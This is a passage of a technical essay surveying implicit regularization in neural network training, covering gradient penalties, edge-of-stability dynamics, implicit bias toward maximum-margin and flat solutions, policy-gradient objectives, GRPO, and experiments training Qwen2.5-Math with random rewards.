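Cattaneo and Shigida tested this on a small transformer trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, until it overfitted. With small batches, a higher ρ mostly improved the model's best predictions on new text, and the trend gradually reversed as the batches got larger. In a language model with 280 million weights, trained on 25 billion tokens, sharpness and gradient size also showed opposite trends at a small and a large batch size. The theory drops several terms and replaces the noise of each weight with a single average, so they trust it only for the direction of the effect.

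A rule with β, ρ, ε and the batch size as inputs could still cover all these cases. But it would describe how strongly a given configuration pushes the size of the gradient up or down, which is different from the claim that training keeps gradients small.

### How well does the modified loss track real networks?

Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01 and compared the run with gradient flow on L and on the modified loss. While the sharpness was below 2/η, flow on the modified loss followed the run visibly better, as Barrett and Dherin's theorem predicts, but the improvement was small because flow on L was already close. Once training reached the edge of stability, both paths drifted far from the run, and only the central flow stayed near it.

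Most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow therefore came from the bouncing, which the modified loss L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² doesn't describe. Cohen and colleagues left the gradient penalty out of their central flows for this reason, although they think it may matter more with momentum. The modified loss is more accurate than L when L is already nearly accurate enough, but it fails during the bouncing, when a correction is most needed.

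### Adding the penalty on purpose

If large steps help because of the penalty, then small steps should help just as much when the penalty is added to the loss. Smith and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, another image classifier. They trained for 6,400 epochs without momentum, at a learning rate of 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002), and added the minibatch penalty with a coefficient λ in place of η. This clearly improved accuracy on new images late in training. The best value of λ was 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), which was also the best learning rate on the original loss.

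They also varied the learning rate with and without the penalty. On the original loss, the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on new images was 2⁻⁶, 16 times the one that gave the highest accuracy on the training images. With the penalty at λ = 2⁻⁶, a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was best for both, so large steps no longer had a special advantage on new images.

Barrett and Dherin had run a simpler version of the experiment, in which an explicit penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on new images by more than 12 percent. They describe it as a control, since it would have cast doubt on their theory if accuracy had not improved.

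Cohen and colleagues point out a confounder. An explicit penalty also changes when the weights start to bounce. If the penalty is (τ/4)‖∇L‖², the limit on sharpness drops from 2/η to

(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

With η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the limit on sharpness drops from 200 to about 78, and the sharpness of a real network did settle near the lower value. The improvement could therefore come from this stricter limit rather than from descent on the modified loss. For the settings Smith and colleagues used, the formula gives a drop from 1,024 to about 304. This is only a rough estimate because they used minibatches, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

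To separate the two explanations, Cohen and colleagues suggest following smooth descent on the modified loss in steps too small to create a limit of their own. They expect that this would not improve accuracy on new data. If they are right, the added penalty works by making the bouncing start earlier.

Another experiment by Smith and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They took n small steps in a row on each minibatch before moving to the next. This keeps the minibatch noise roughly the same for a given total movement, but it weakens the gradient penalty, which depends on the size of the individual steps. The best accuracy fell from 93.5 percent with n = 1 to 88.8 percent with n = 16, even though the network with n = 16 received 16 times as many updates. The drop is good evidence that noise alone doesn't account for the benefit of ordinary training. But smaller steps also raise the limit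 on sharpness, so we can't tell from the drop which effect of large steps was lost. Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations play a part.

### Taking away the supposed cause

One can also remove the noise or the steps and see whether networks still do well on new data. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed the noise by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. The network reached 95.68 percent accuracy on new images, comparable to a strong minibatch baseline. Training still altered the images at random, but when they removed this last source of randomness, the network still reached more than 95 percent.

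The result shows that good performance doesn't require minibatch noise, but the gradient penalty could still be a cause, because Geiping and colleagues added one to the loss to replace the noise. They also trained for longer and capped the size of the gradients, and default full-batch training without these changes did badly. Their study therefore shows that a deliberate penalty, along with other changes, can produce the good performance people had credited to noise. The confounder that Cohen and colleagues describe applies here too, and they name this study as an example.

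Chiang and colleagues removed gradient descent altogether. Their procedure, guess and check, repeatedly draws random weights until a set fits the training data. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), networks found this way did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. Since guess and check has no steps and no learning rate, Barrett and Dherin's correction can't have contributed to this result.

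*Neural Redshift* (2024) traces the result to how a network's weights encode a function. Most random settings of the weights produce simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data tends to fit new data too. The result also held with a different loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Some settings fit the training data but do badly on new data, though random draws rarely produce them.

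However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in some cases guess and check does worse than gradient descent as networks get wider. In experiments on matrix factorization, where the task is to find matrices whose product matches known data, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout. *Deep lifts* (2026) reports that neural networks can generalize even with "the dumbest optimizer." So not every network needs a gradient penalty to generalize, though the penalty may still help networks trained by gradient descent, particularly wide ones.

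These experiments are only indirect evidence for the robustness test. They measure accuracy on new data, and training could consistently lower a quantity unrelated to that accuracy. Guess and check shows that networks can generalize without the penalty, but gradient descent may still lower it.

A more direct approach is to estimate the regularizer from training runs. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the updates depart from what the loss alone would produce, then looks for the penalty whose gradient best accounts for the difference. Applied to gradient descent, this method recovered the coefficient η/4 without assuming it. That supports the correction as a description of the path training takes, whatever its effect on accuracy.

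Their other results show that a single run is not enough to identify the penalty. They studied early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum, in a linear model with ten weights. Theory gives the exact penalty here, a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries, but the final weights of one run give only ten equations. When they restricted the matrix to ten entries, they could fit it to one run, and retraining with that penalty instead of early stopping gave exactly the same weights, even though the matrix was wrong. They recovered the right matrix by combining runs on ten different datasets.

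Rudoler and colleagues then tried to explain dropout, which many researchers have compared to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They fitted such a penalty to networks trained with dropout on MNIST, and it accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient. When they replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained from the same starting weights, the networks did not recover their accuracy on new images.

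## What is minimized once the training loss reaches zero?

A regularizer is most likely to explain a run when many settings of the weights have zero loss, because the stated loss is the same for all of them. Networks with more weights than training examples usually have many such settings. Each example fitted exactly imposes one condition on the weights. If the conditions are independent, a network with D weights and n examples has a zero-loss set of D − n dimensions, as Li, Wang and Arora point out in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, or gradient descent on minibatches.) With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the weights could move in 950,000 independent directions without changing the loss.

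According to Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), most zero-loss solutions do badly on new data, yet training tends to find ones that do well. Researchers have therefore looked for a function R such that training ends at the zero-loss weights with the lowest R. On this reading, training has a ranked objective in which the loss comes first and R only breaks ties.

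### One equation with many solutions

Suppose a model predicts β₁ + 2β₂ for a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and label 2. The loss ½(β₁ + 2β₂ − 2)² is zero at every point (β₁, β₂) on a line that includes (2, 0), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1). *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², which makes them very simple two-layer networks. All the u's and v's start at the same value α, so β starts at (0, 0) whatever α is.

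Let r be the error, β₁ + 2β₂ − 2, and let x = (1, 2) be the inputs. Under gradient flow,

duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢvᵢ

so each uᵢ grows by some factor while vᵢ shrinks by the same factor. It follows that

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢs)

where s measures how much correction has built up so far. The run ends when s is large enough to satisfy the equation.

| α | Final s | Final β | Euclidean length of β | Sum of absolute values |
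|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | (0.39, 0.80) | 0.894 | 1.197 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | (0.10, 0.95) | 0.957 | 1.048 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | (0.01, 0.995) | 0.995 | 1.005 |

A run with α = 1 ends close to the shortest solution, (0.4, 0.8), and a run with α = 0.01 ends close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 1). When α is large, s stays small, and sinh(xᵢs) is nearly proportional to xᵢ. When α is small, the coefficients have to grow exponentially from near zero, and the one with the larger input ends up much larger than the other.

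Woodworth and colleagues found the function that each run minimizes among the solutions:

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The slope of Q with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²), which equals xᵢs at the end of the run. The gradient of Q is therefore proportional to x, so moving along the line of solutions doesn't change Q to first order, as must be true at a constrained minimum. The same formula works for any dataset on which gradient flow reaches zero loss.

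But Q changes with α, and so can its ranking of solutions. For α = 1, Q is 0.198 at (0.4, 0.8) and 0.245 at (0, 1). For α = 0.01, the values are 9.31 and 8.21, so (0, 1) now has the lower Q. A single tie-breaker can therefore cover runs with different starting scales only if it takes α as an input. The small-start limit can also be hard to reach, since Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee for it requires an exponentially small α. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) illustrates its theory of that limit with a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, which requires special high-precision arithmetic, and acknowledges that such starts are impractical.

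None of these regularizers falls during the run, either. β starts at zero, so its length, the sum of its absolute values and Q do too, and all three rise until the model fits the example. If the β's are themselves the weights, the squared distance to each solution falls, as in any least-squares problem. It falls by the same amount for every solution, so the solution nearest at the start stays nearest, and the run ends there. The tie-breaker for ordinary linear regression is therefore the distance from the starting weights, and it favors short solutions only because people tend to start near zero.

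### Noise acts like a smaller start

With one training example, a minibatch can't differ from the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) analyzes how minibatch noise affects the same kind of model when there are many examples. Under gradient flow, the product uᵢvᵢ never changes, so it still equals α² when training ends. A discrete gradient step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − c and vᵢ by 1 + c, where c is the learning rate times the error times the input, so it multiplies the product by 1 − c². Errors average out less on a minibatch than on the full dataset, so c² is larger and the product shrinks faster.

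The run then ends at the solution that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller starting scale,

αᵢ exp(−2ηkᵢ ∫L dt)

where kᵢ is the mean square of the i-th input and the integral adds up the loss over the whole run. The more slowly the loss falls, the smaller this effective scale becomes. The proof assumes that some solution fits the data exactly and that the learning rate is below a certain bound. It also replaces the discrete steps with a continuous random process, and its conclusion holds with high probability.

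Pesme and colleagues checked the prediction on a problem with 40 examples and 100 unknown coefficients, only five of which were nonzero. They trained with minibatches from α = 0.01, added up the loss, computed the effective scale, and ran full-batch gradient descent from that scale. Both runs converged to the same solution. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to discrete steps and any number of layers.

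The robustness test succeeds here, but awkwardly, because two runs that differ only in their seed can accumulate different amounts of loss and therefore minimize different functions. One can compute the current scale from the weights at any time, as √(uᵢvᵢ), but the final scale only once the run is over.

### The maximum margin

In one classification case, the starting weights do not affect which classifier gradient descent approaches. Suppose a linear classifier predicts one of two classes from the sign of w · x, and some w classifies every training example correctly. Let z be w · x times the correct label, which is 1 or −1. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is never zero, so gradient descent keeps lowering it by making w longer without limit. Only the direction of w affects the predicted classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable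 Data* (2017) that this direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes.

The theorem holds for any starting weights, provided that a boundary through the origin separates the classes, the loss is smooth and always decreasing with an exponential tail, and the learning rate is below a stability bound. Once the weight vector is long, an example's contribution to the gradient is roughly e^(−z), so the examples nearest the boundary outweigh all the others. The weights become a combination of those examples, and the finite starting weights make less and less difference.

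A single example with inputs (1, 2) and label 1 illustrates the result. Every gradient step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights, so weights that start at (5, 0) move through points of the form (5 + k, 2k), and their direction approaches that of (1, 2). The direction also depends on the optimizer. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope, would change only the second weight here, and the direction would approach (0, 1). In general, coordinate descent with small steps maximizes the margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their Euclidean length. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam also changes the result.

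The starting weights also lose their influence very slowly. The gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps. In the run from (5, 0), the weights are about (8.6, 7.2) when the loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, and they still point 23 degrees away from (1, 2). In a run from (0, 0), the weights point exactly along (1, 2) after the first step. For this reason, Vardi warns that results about infinitely long training may not suffice in practice.

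Vardi's survey also describes an extension to networks whose output scales as a power of the overall size of the weights, such as many ReLU networks. If the loss gets low enough, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the corresponding maximum-margin problem, regardless of initialization. But a KKT point might not even be a local optimum, so this result doesn't show that training maximizes the margin.

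### Noisy labels and flat solutions

With a squared loss, the initial weights can lose their influence if training never stops changing the weights. Ordinary minibatch training stops changing them at zero loss, because every example's gradient is zero there. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) kept the weights changing by adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step.

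In the earlier example with ab = 3/4, whose loss is ½(3/2 − 2ab)², gradient descent shrinks b² − a² only while the error, 2ab − 3/2, is not zero. If the program randomly adds 1 to the label 3/2 or subtracts 1 from it, the error never stays at zero for long, and b² − a² keeps shrinking. With η = 0.01, it halves about every 1,600 steps, until a and b are nearly equal. The total curvature (the sum of the eigenvalues of the Hessian) is 4(a² + b²) on the zero-loss curve. When training with this noise starts from the point that full-batch training reached without it, the total curvature falls from about 16 to 6, the lowest value on the curve.

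In larger networks the noise pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley, much as the bouncing does at the edge of stability. Blanc and colleagues prove that zero-error weights attract nearby runs only if their total curvature is a local minimum among zero-error weights. They assume a squared loss, a network with bounded derivatives up to third order, and independent, bounded noise of constant variance.

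In one experiment, small two-layer ReLU networks learned to draw a curve through 12 points. Five random starts without label noise gave five different curves, while all ten starts with label noise gave simple ones. In another run, training with label noise first brought the error close to zero and then, much more slowly, shortened the curve to a length of about 4.3, whereas training without it stopped at a length of about 5.2.

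*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) turns this local result into a global one. It shows that training with label noise behaves like descent on L + λR, where λ is ησ²/B, σ² is the variance of the noise and B is the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the total curvature, and for larger ones it penalizes the largest eigenvalues more heavily. The paper proves that training comes close to a point where the slope of L + λR is nearly zero, assuming a smooth network, a start near zero loss, a learning rate below the stability limit, and a loss that isn't too flat near its minima.

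Li and colleagues take the learning rate η to zero while the number of steps grows like 1/η². In that limit, the weights move within the zero-loss set, following gradient flow on the total curvature of the loss. The result requires this set to be a smooth surface, with the loss curving upward in every direction that leads away from it.

We can apply this to the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. At zero loss the total curvature is

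4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²)

which is lowest at β = (2, 0), where it can be as low as 8. At (0, 1) it is at least 16. So label noise with a very small learning rate takes the run to (2, 0) from almost every start, while a tiny start without noise takes it to (0, 1), at the other end of the table's range and beyond. In the problems that Li and colleagues analyze, the inputs are random and equally large on average. The flattest solution is then also the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. They prove that label noise can recover κ nonzero coefficients out of d from a number of examples proportional to κ log d, even from a large start. Full-batch gradient descent from such a start needs a number proportional to d.

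Damian and colleagues found supporting evidence in a realistic network. They started a ResNet-18 from two sets of weights that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but did badly on new ones. The first set had 76 percent accuracy on new images, and the second had 48 percent because the network had first memorized random labels. With label noise, accuracy rose as total curvature fell. The network matched an ordinary minibatch run when started from the first set and came within 1 percentage point when started from the second. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) likewise found that total curvature decreased under label noise, while minibatch training without it ended with a much larger error on new data.

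The result depends on the kind of noise. Li and colleagues' formula gives a different drift when the noise is equally strong in every direction, and for some noise there is no regularizer. Damian and colleagues constructed a model with six weights and 13 training examples that no setting of the weights can fit exactly. In simulations of ordinary minibatch training, two of the weights moved repeatedly around a circle. A function that decreased all the way around would have to be lower after a full lap, but its value would have to be the same because the weights were back where they started. So on this dataset, no fixed function of the weights can keep decreasing along the averaged path.

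### A neuron without a regularizer

Even without noise, there may be no function of the weights whose minimum determines which zero-loss solution training reaches. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) consider a single neuron that outputs w · x when this is positive and zero otherwise, trained by gradient flow from w = 0 on different datasets. Suppose that whenever the flow reaches zero loss, it minimizes the same function R among the zero-loss weights, whatever the dataset. They prove that R must then be constant except possibly at w = 0, so it can't be used to predict which nonzero solution the flow reaches.

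The proof uses three training examples with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and labels 16, 18 and 0. For any γ, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples as long as s is not positive. But the flow ends at a different s for each γ:

| γ | Final value of the third weight, s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

The third example pushes the third weight down only while the neuron's output on that example is positive. Once the output reaches zero, the example stops contributing to the gradient and the third weight stops changing. The value of γ determines how far the weight falls before then.

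All four endpoints are solutions for all four datasets. Since R has to be lowest at a different endpoint for each dataset, it must have the same value at all four. So R doesn't change between (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.04), a small move at right angles to the first vector. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole run, and scaling the labels scales it, so the same is true of any vector and a correspondingly small move at right angles to it. Such moves can take two neighboring vectors of equal length to a common point, so R is the same for all vectors of that length. Each move also makes the vector slightly longer, so repeated moves connect every length to every other, and R is the same for all of them.

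The theorem rules out fixed functions of the weights, but an objective rule may also depend on the data. If that dependence is unrestricted, a rule always exists. For example, Vardi and Shamir give a function that is 0 at the weights that gradient flow returns for the dataset and 1 everywhere else. This function is uninformative because it only records where training ended. A useful rule would have to depend on the data in some simple way, and they leave open whether one exists.

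They also show that if the flow starts at zero and reaches zero loss, its endpoint w is at most twice as long as the shortest solution. The distance to the shortest solution never increases during the run, so the endpoint is no farther from that solution than zero was, and the factor of 2 follows from the triangle inequality. In their example, even with γ = 5, the endpoint is only less than a tenth of a percent longer than the shortest solution. "Training finds a short solution" can therefore be a good description of this neuron even though "training minimizes length among solutions" is false.

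### The loss first, then a regularizer?

The robustness test can't assess a ranked objective as it stands. If a lower loss always outweighs a higher R, a run counts as improving whenever the loss falls. Under gradient flow the loss falls until the run stops, so every R would pass. To test R, we have to compare a run's endpoint with the other zero-loss weights it could have reached.

Each tie-breaker holds across a much narrower range of training settings than the loss does. For the equation β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, the loss reaches zero in every case, but the solution training reaches depends on the starting scale and on whether the labels are noisy. For separable classification, it depends on the optimizer. One could write a single rule that includes all of these settings, but the loss is the part that would stay the same across them.

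Training processes also differ in how they respond to moving the weights by hand. If someone moves the weights of a finished run to a zero-loss solution with higher R, gradient flow leaves them there because the slope is zero. R then summarizes how the starting point and the path led to one solution instead of another, and calling it a second objective adds little. By contrast, training with label noise moves away from the worse solution, as the ResNet-18 did, and a linear classifier eventually returns to the maximum-margin direction.

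However, the loss is not really tied in either of those cases. Label noise keeps the weights slightly off the zero-loss set. When the learning rate is small, the resulting average loss against the original labels is about λ/4 times the total curvature, which equals λR. In the example with ab = 3/4, the average loss falls from about 0.043 to about 0.015 as the curvature falls from 16 to 6. A windowed average of the stated loss therefore also passes the test during the drift, without a regularizer. For the linear classifier, the loss is always above zero, and among weights of the same very large Euclidean length, it is lowest close to the maximum-margin direction. The optimizer determines which measure of length applies.

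## Does the stated reward pass in reinforcement learning?

In the cases so far, the program could compute the slope of the stated loss directly, at least on a minibatch. In reinforcement learning it usually can't, because the reward comes from outside the network, for example from a game's score or a program that checks answers. Policy-gradient methods instead use a network, called a policy, that gives a probability to each thing it might do. The program samples behavior from the policy, scores it, and adjusts the weights to make well-scored behavior more likely. The programmer's objective is the expected reward, J, the average score over everything the policy might do. Since J should be high, the candidate objective to minimize is −J, and the robustness test checks whether J consistently rises.

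The simplest method, REINFORCE, samples a behavior y with reward R and moves the weights along R∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of y under the policy. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this update, averaged over all behaviors, is exactly ∇J. With small steps and enough samples, J therefore passes for the same reason the loss passes under gradient descent. But most programs use a modified update.

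### An update that is no function's gradient

In tasks with many steps, it is hard to tell which action earned a reward that came much later. Programmers therefore often use discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If the objective is the discounted total from the start of an episode, its gradient multiplies the contribution of the action at step t by γᵗ, because any reward that action leads to comes at least t steps after the start.

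Many programs leave this factor out. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), Nota and Thomas checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that none included the factor. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission. According to *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), researchers have often mistaken the shortened update for the gradient of the discounted objective.

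Nota and Thomas prove that it need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the policy first chooses whether to continue, with probability p₁. If it continues, it makes a second choice, which earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂. A separate weight controls each probability. If p₁′ and p₂′ are the slopes of the probabilities with respect to their own weights, the shortened update is

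(γp₁′p₂, p₁p₂′)

If this update were the gradient of some function, adding it up along a path would give the change in that function, so any two paths between the same endpoints would give the same total. Suppose γ = 0.5 and both probabilities go from 0.2 to 0.8. Raising p₁ first gives a total of 0.54, and raising p₂ first gives 0.36. Nota and Thomas show that this mismatch occurs in every region of the weights, however small, and for every γ below 1. It arises because the update weights each state by how often the policy reaches it, but doesn't account for how changing the policy changes those frequencies.

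Knowing how the weights move everywhere therefore doesn't identify a unique objective here, although under ordinary distances it would identify L for gradient flow. The expected reward still passes the robustness test in this example. Without discounting, it is p₁p₂, and the shortened update is the gradient of p₁p₂ with the first component multiplied by γ. This is equivalent to lowering the learning rate for one weight, so p₁p₂ rises from every starting point.

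A different example from Nota and Thomas is worse for the stated reward. A single weight sets the probability p of choosing action A in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, A earns 1 and the alternative earns −1. In the second, A earns −2 and the alternative earns 2, but A then leads to a reward of 100 and the alternative to −100. The expected first reward is 2p − 1 and the expected total is 198p − 99, so always choosing A is best by either measure. The shortened update considers only immediate rewards, but it does so in both states:

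2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p)

p falls toward 0 from every starting point, and the total approaches −99, its lowest possible value. The true gradient for γ = 0 would include only the first state and would raise p.

With only one weight, any continuous update is the gradient of some function, and this one is the gradient of −2p. Whether an update is a gradient therefore doesn't determine what consistently rises, since the stated reward can pass when the update isn't the gradient of any function and fail when it is.

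Nota and Thomas described the theorem's limits in an October 2026 revision. The shortened update is still a gradient in some tasks, such as those with one-step episodes. The theorem also doesn't cover the functions that some algorithms, such as PPO, build from a fixed batch of past behavior and then increase by gradient ascent. The example with γ = 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that long tasks can produce similar failures at γ = 0.99. They also acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice and that nobody fully understands why.

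### Which average does GRPO raise?

When people train language models to reason, the program usually scores each complete answer once, so the missing discount factor doesn't matter. But another modification does matter, and it is part of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for this training. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

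Davis and Recht show that several popular methods climb the average, over all questions, of some increasing function h(p), where p is the probability of answering a question correctly. For REINFORCE, h(p) is p itself, so the average is the expected reward. For a method that trains only on the correct answers in each group, it is close to log p. For GRPO, it is close to arcsin√p. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update for one question is

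∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin√p)

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. A change in p, the probability of a correct answer, counts about twice as much as in REINFORCE when p = 0.5, and about ten times as much when p = 0.01.

Suppose there are two questions, and training makes the model slightly worse at the easier one and slightly better at the harder one.

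| | Easier question, p | Harder question, p | Average success | Sum of arcsin√p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.886 |
| After | 0.48 | 0.025 | 0.2525 | 0.924 |

From the first row to the second, the expected reward falls but GRPO's transformed objective rises. The two objectives can conflict because a network uses the same weights for every question. If each question had its own weights, training on either objective would raise both probabilities. If training can only move between these two rows, REINFORCE moves toward the first and the idealized form of GRPO moves toward the second. The stated reward then fails the test, and the cause is neither noise nor overly large steps.

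The arcsine is exact only for very large groups and without the small constant that GRPO adds to prevent division by zero. With 16 answers per question, Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives factors of about 1.9 and 3.7 instead of 2 and 10. GRPO would still move toward the second row, but much less strongly. A large constant makes h behave more like p, so the choice of constant also affects which average goes up.

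Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. With a single question, every h rises whenever p rises. If a network can learn to answer every question correctly, every h also has the same best outcome. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard classification losses, neither of which is always better. Their view is reasonable if one cares about the best possible outcome, but many networks never reach it, and the robustness test covers the whole run.

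They also show how to weight the answers so that training approximately raises the average over questions of any chosen smooth increasing function h. A programmer can thus change what training raises without changing the reward. If the weighting is a setting of one process, no single average over questions passes the test under every setting. If each weighting defines its own process, each process has its own objective.

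### Training on random rewards

The retargeting check changes the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that Alibaba specialized for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO on math questions, changing only the rule for awarding a reward of 1 between runs. They then measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, which was 49.4 percent before training.

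| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | a wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The random reward is the most puzzling because its expected value is 0.5 whatever the weights are, so it can't rise and can't explain a systematic change. The improvement also shouldn't come from the coin flips rewarding mostly correct answers because, as Shao and colleagues point out, most of the penalized answers would be correct too. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the two effects should cancel.

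When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other models, GRPO did not always improve mathematical accuracy. The other Qwen2.5 models generally improved with most of the rewards, although the smaller ones gained less from random rewards. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. Accuracy therefore fails as a candidate once the variation set includes different starting models, even though it passes for one model under all five rewards.

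Shao and colleagues looked for something that training was amplifying in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, 65 percent of the model's answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9 percent when it wrote code and much lower when it did not. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90 percent or more. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent without any training, but the same prompt cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

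Writing code isn't a fixed objective of GRPO either. With true rewards, the share of answers with code rose at first and then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92 percent of its answers but did worse when it used code, and training on true rewards made it write less code.

### Does clipping explain the gains?

To explain the effect of random rewards, Shao and colleagues proposed that GRPO favors whatever a model already does often. GRPO uses each batch of answers for several updates, and a safeguard called clipping limits how much those updates can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token that starts at a probability of 0.02 stops being reinforced once it passes 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Averaged over random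 rewards, clipping pulls probabilities back toward the permitted range from both sides. Common tokens never reach the upper limit, so clipping only pulls them upward.

On this account, training with a random reward still promotes the model's existing habits, which helps only if those habits are good. Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. Accuracy rose by about 21 points with clipping and showed no reliable gain without it. However, when they turned clipping off in the code and tried several seeds, the results varied widely, and some runs reached high accuracy. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of a February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation.

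Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the algorithm as well as the reward. With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left performance flat, while GRPO and PPO could raise or lower it considerably. On a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO still favored the options that were more likely at the start, but REINFORCE didn't. These results support the idea that GRPO has a bias of its own, but suggest that the bias doesn't reliably improve reasoning.

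Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model and most of the same settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of the tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But with random rewards, the unclipped part is equally likely to push in either direction, so it tends to cancel over many answers, while even a small bias from clipping can build up. The conflicting runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is, though a handful of runs can't establish a pass rate when results vary this much between seeds.

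Chen and colleagues found that, under random rewards, entropy (a measure of how varied a model's answers are) consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. GRPO therefore doesn't lower entropy under every setting, and since accuracy could improve in both cases, a fall in entropy can't be the general explanation for the gains.

They suggest instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already right. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. In their calculation, using random rewards instead of true ones reduces the push toward correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. This loss equals the whole push from true rewards, so on average nothing is left to improve the model. The calculation may help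 explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they get better.

### Had the model seen the questions before?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the benchmark in training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its share was zero. Random rewards might therefore have helped the model recall answers from its earlier training. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions were newer than the models, the rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

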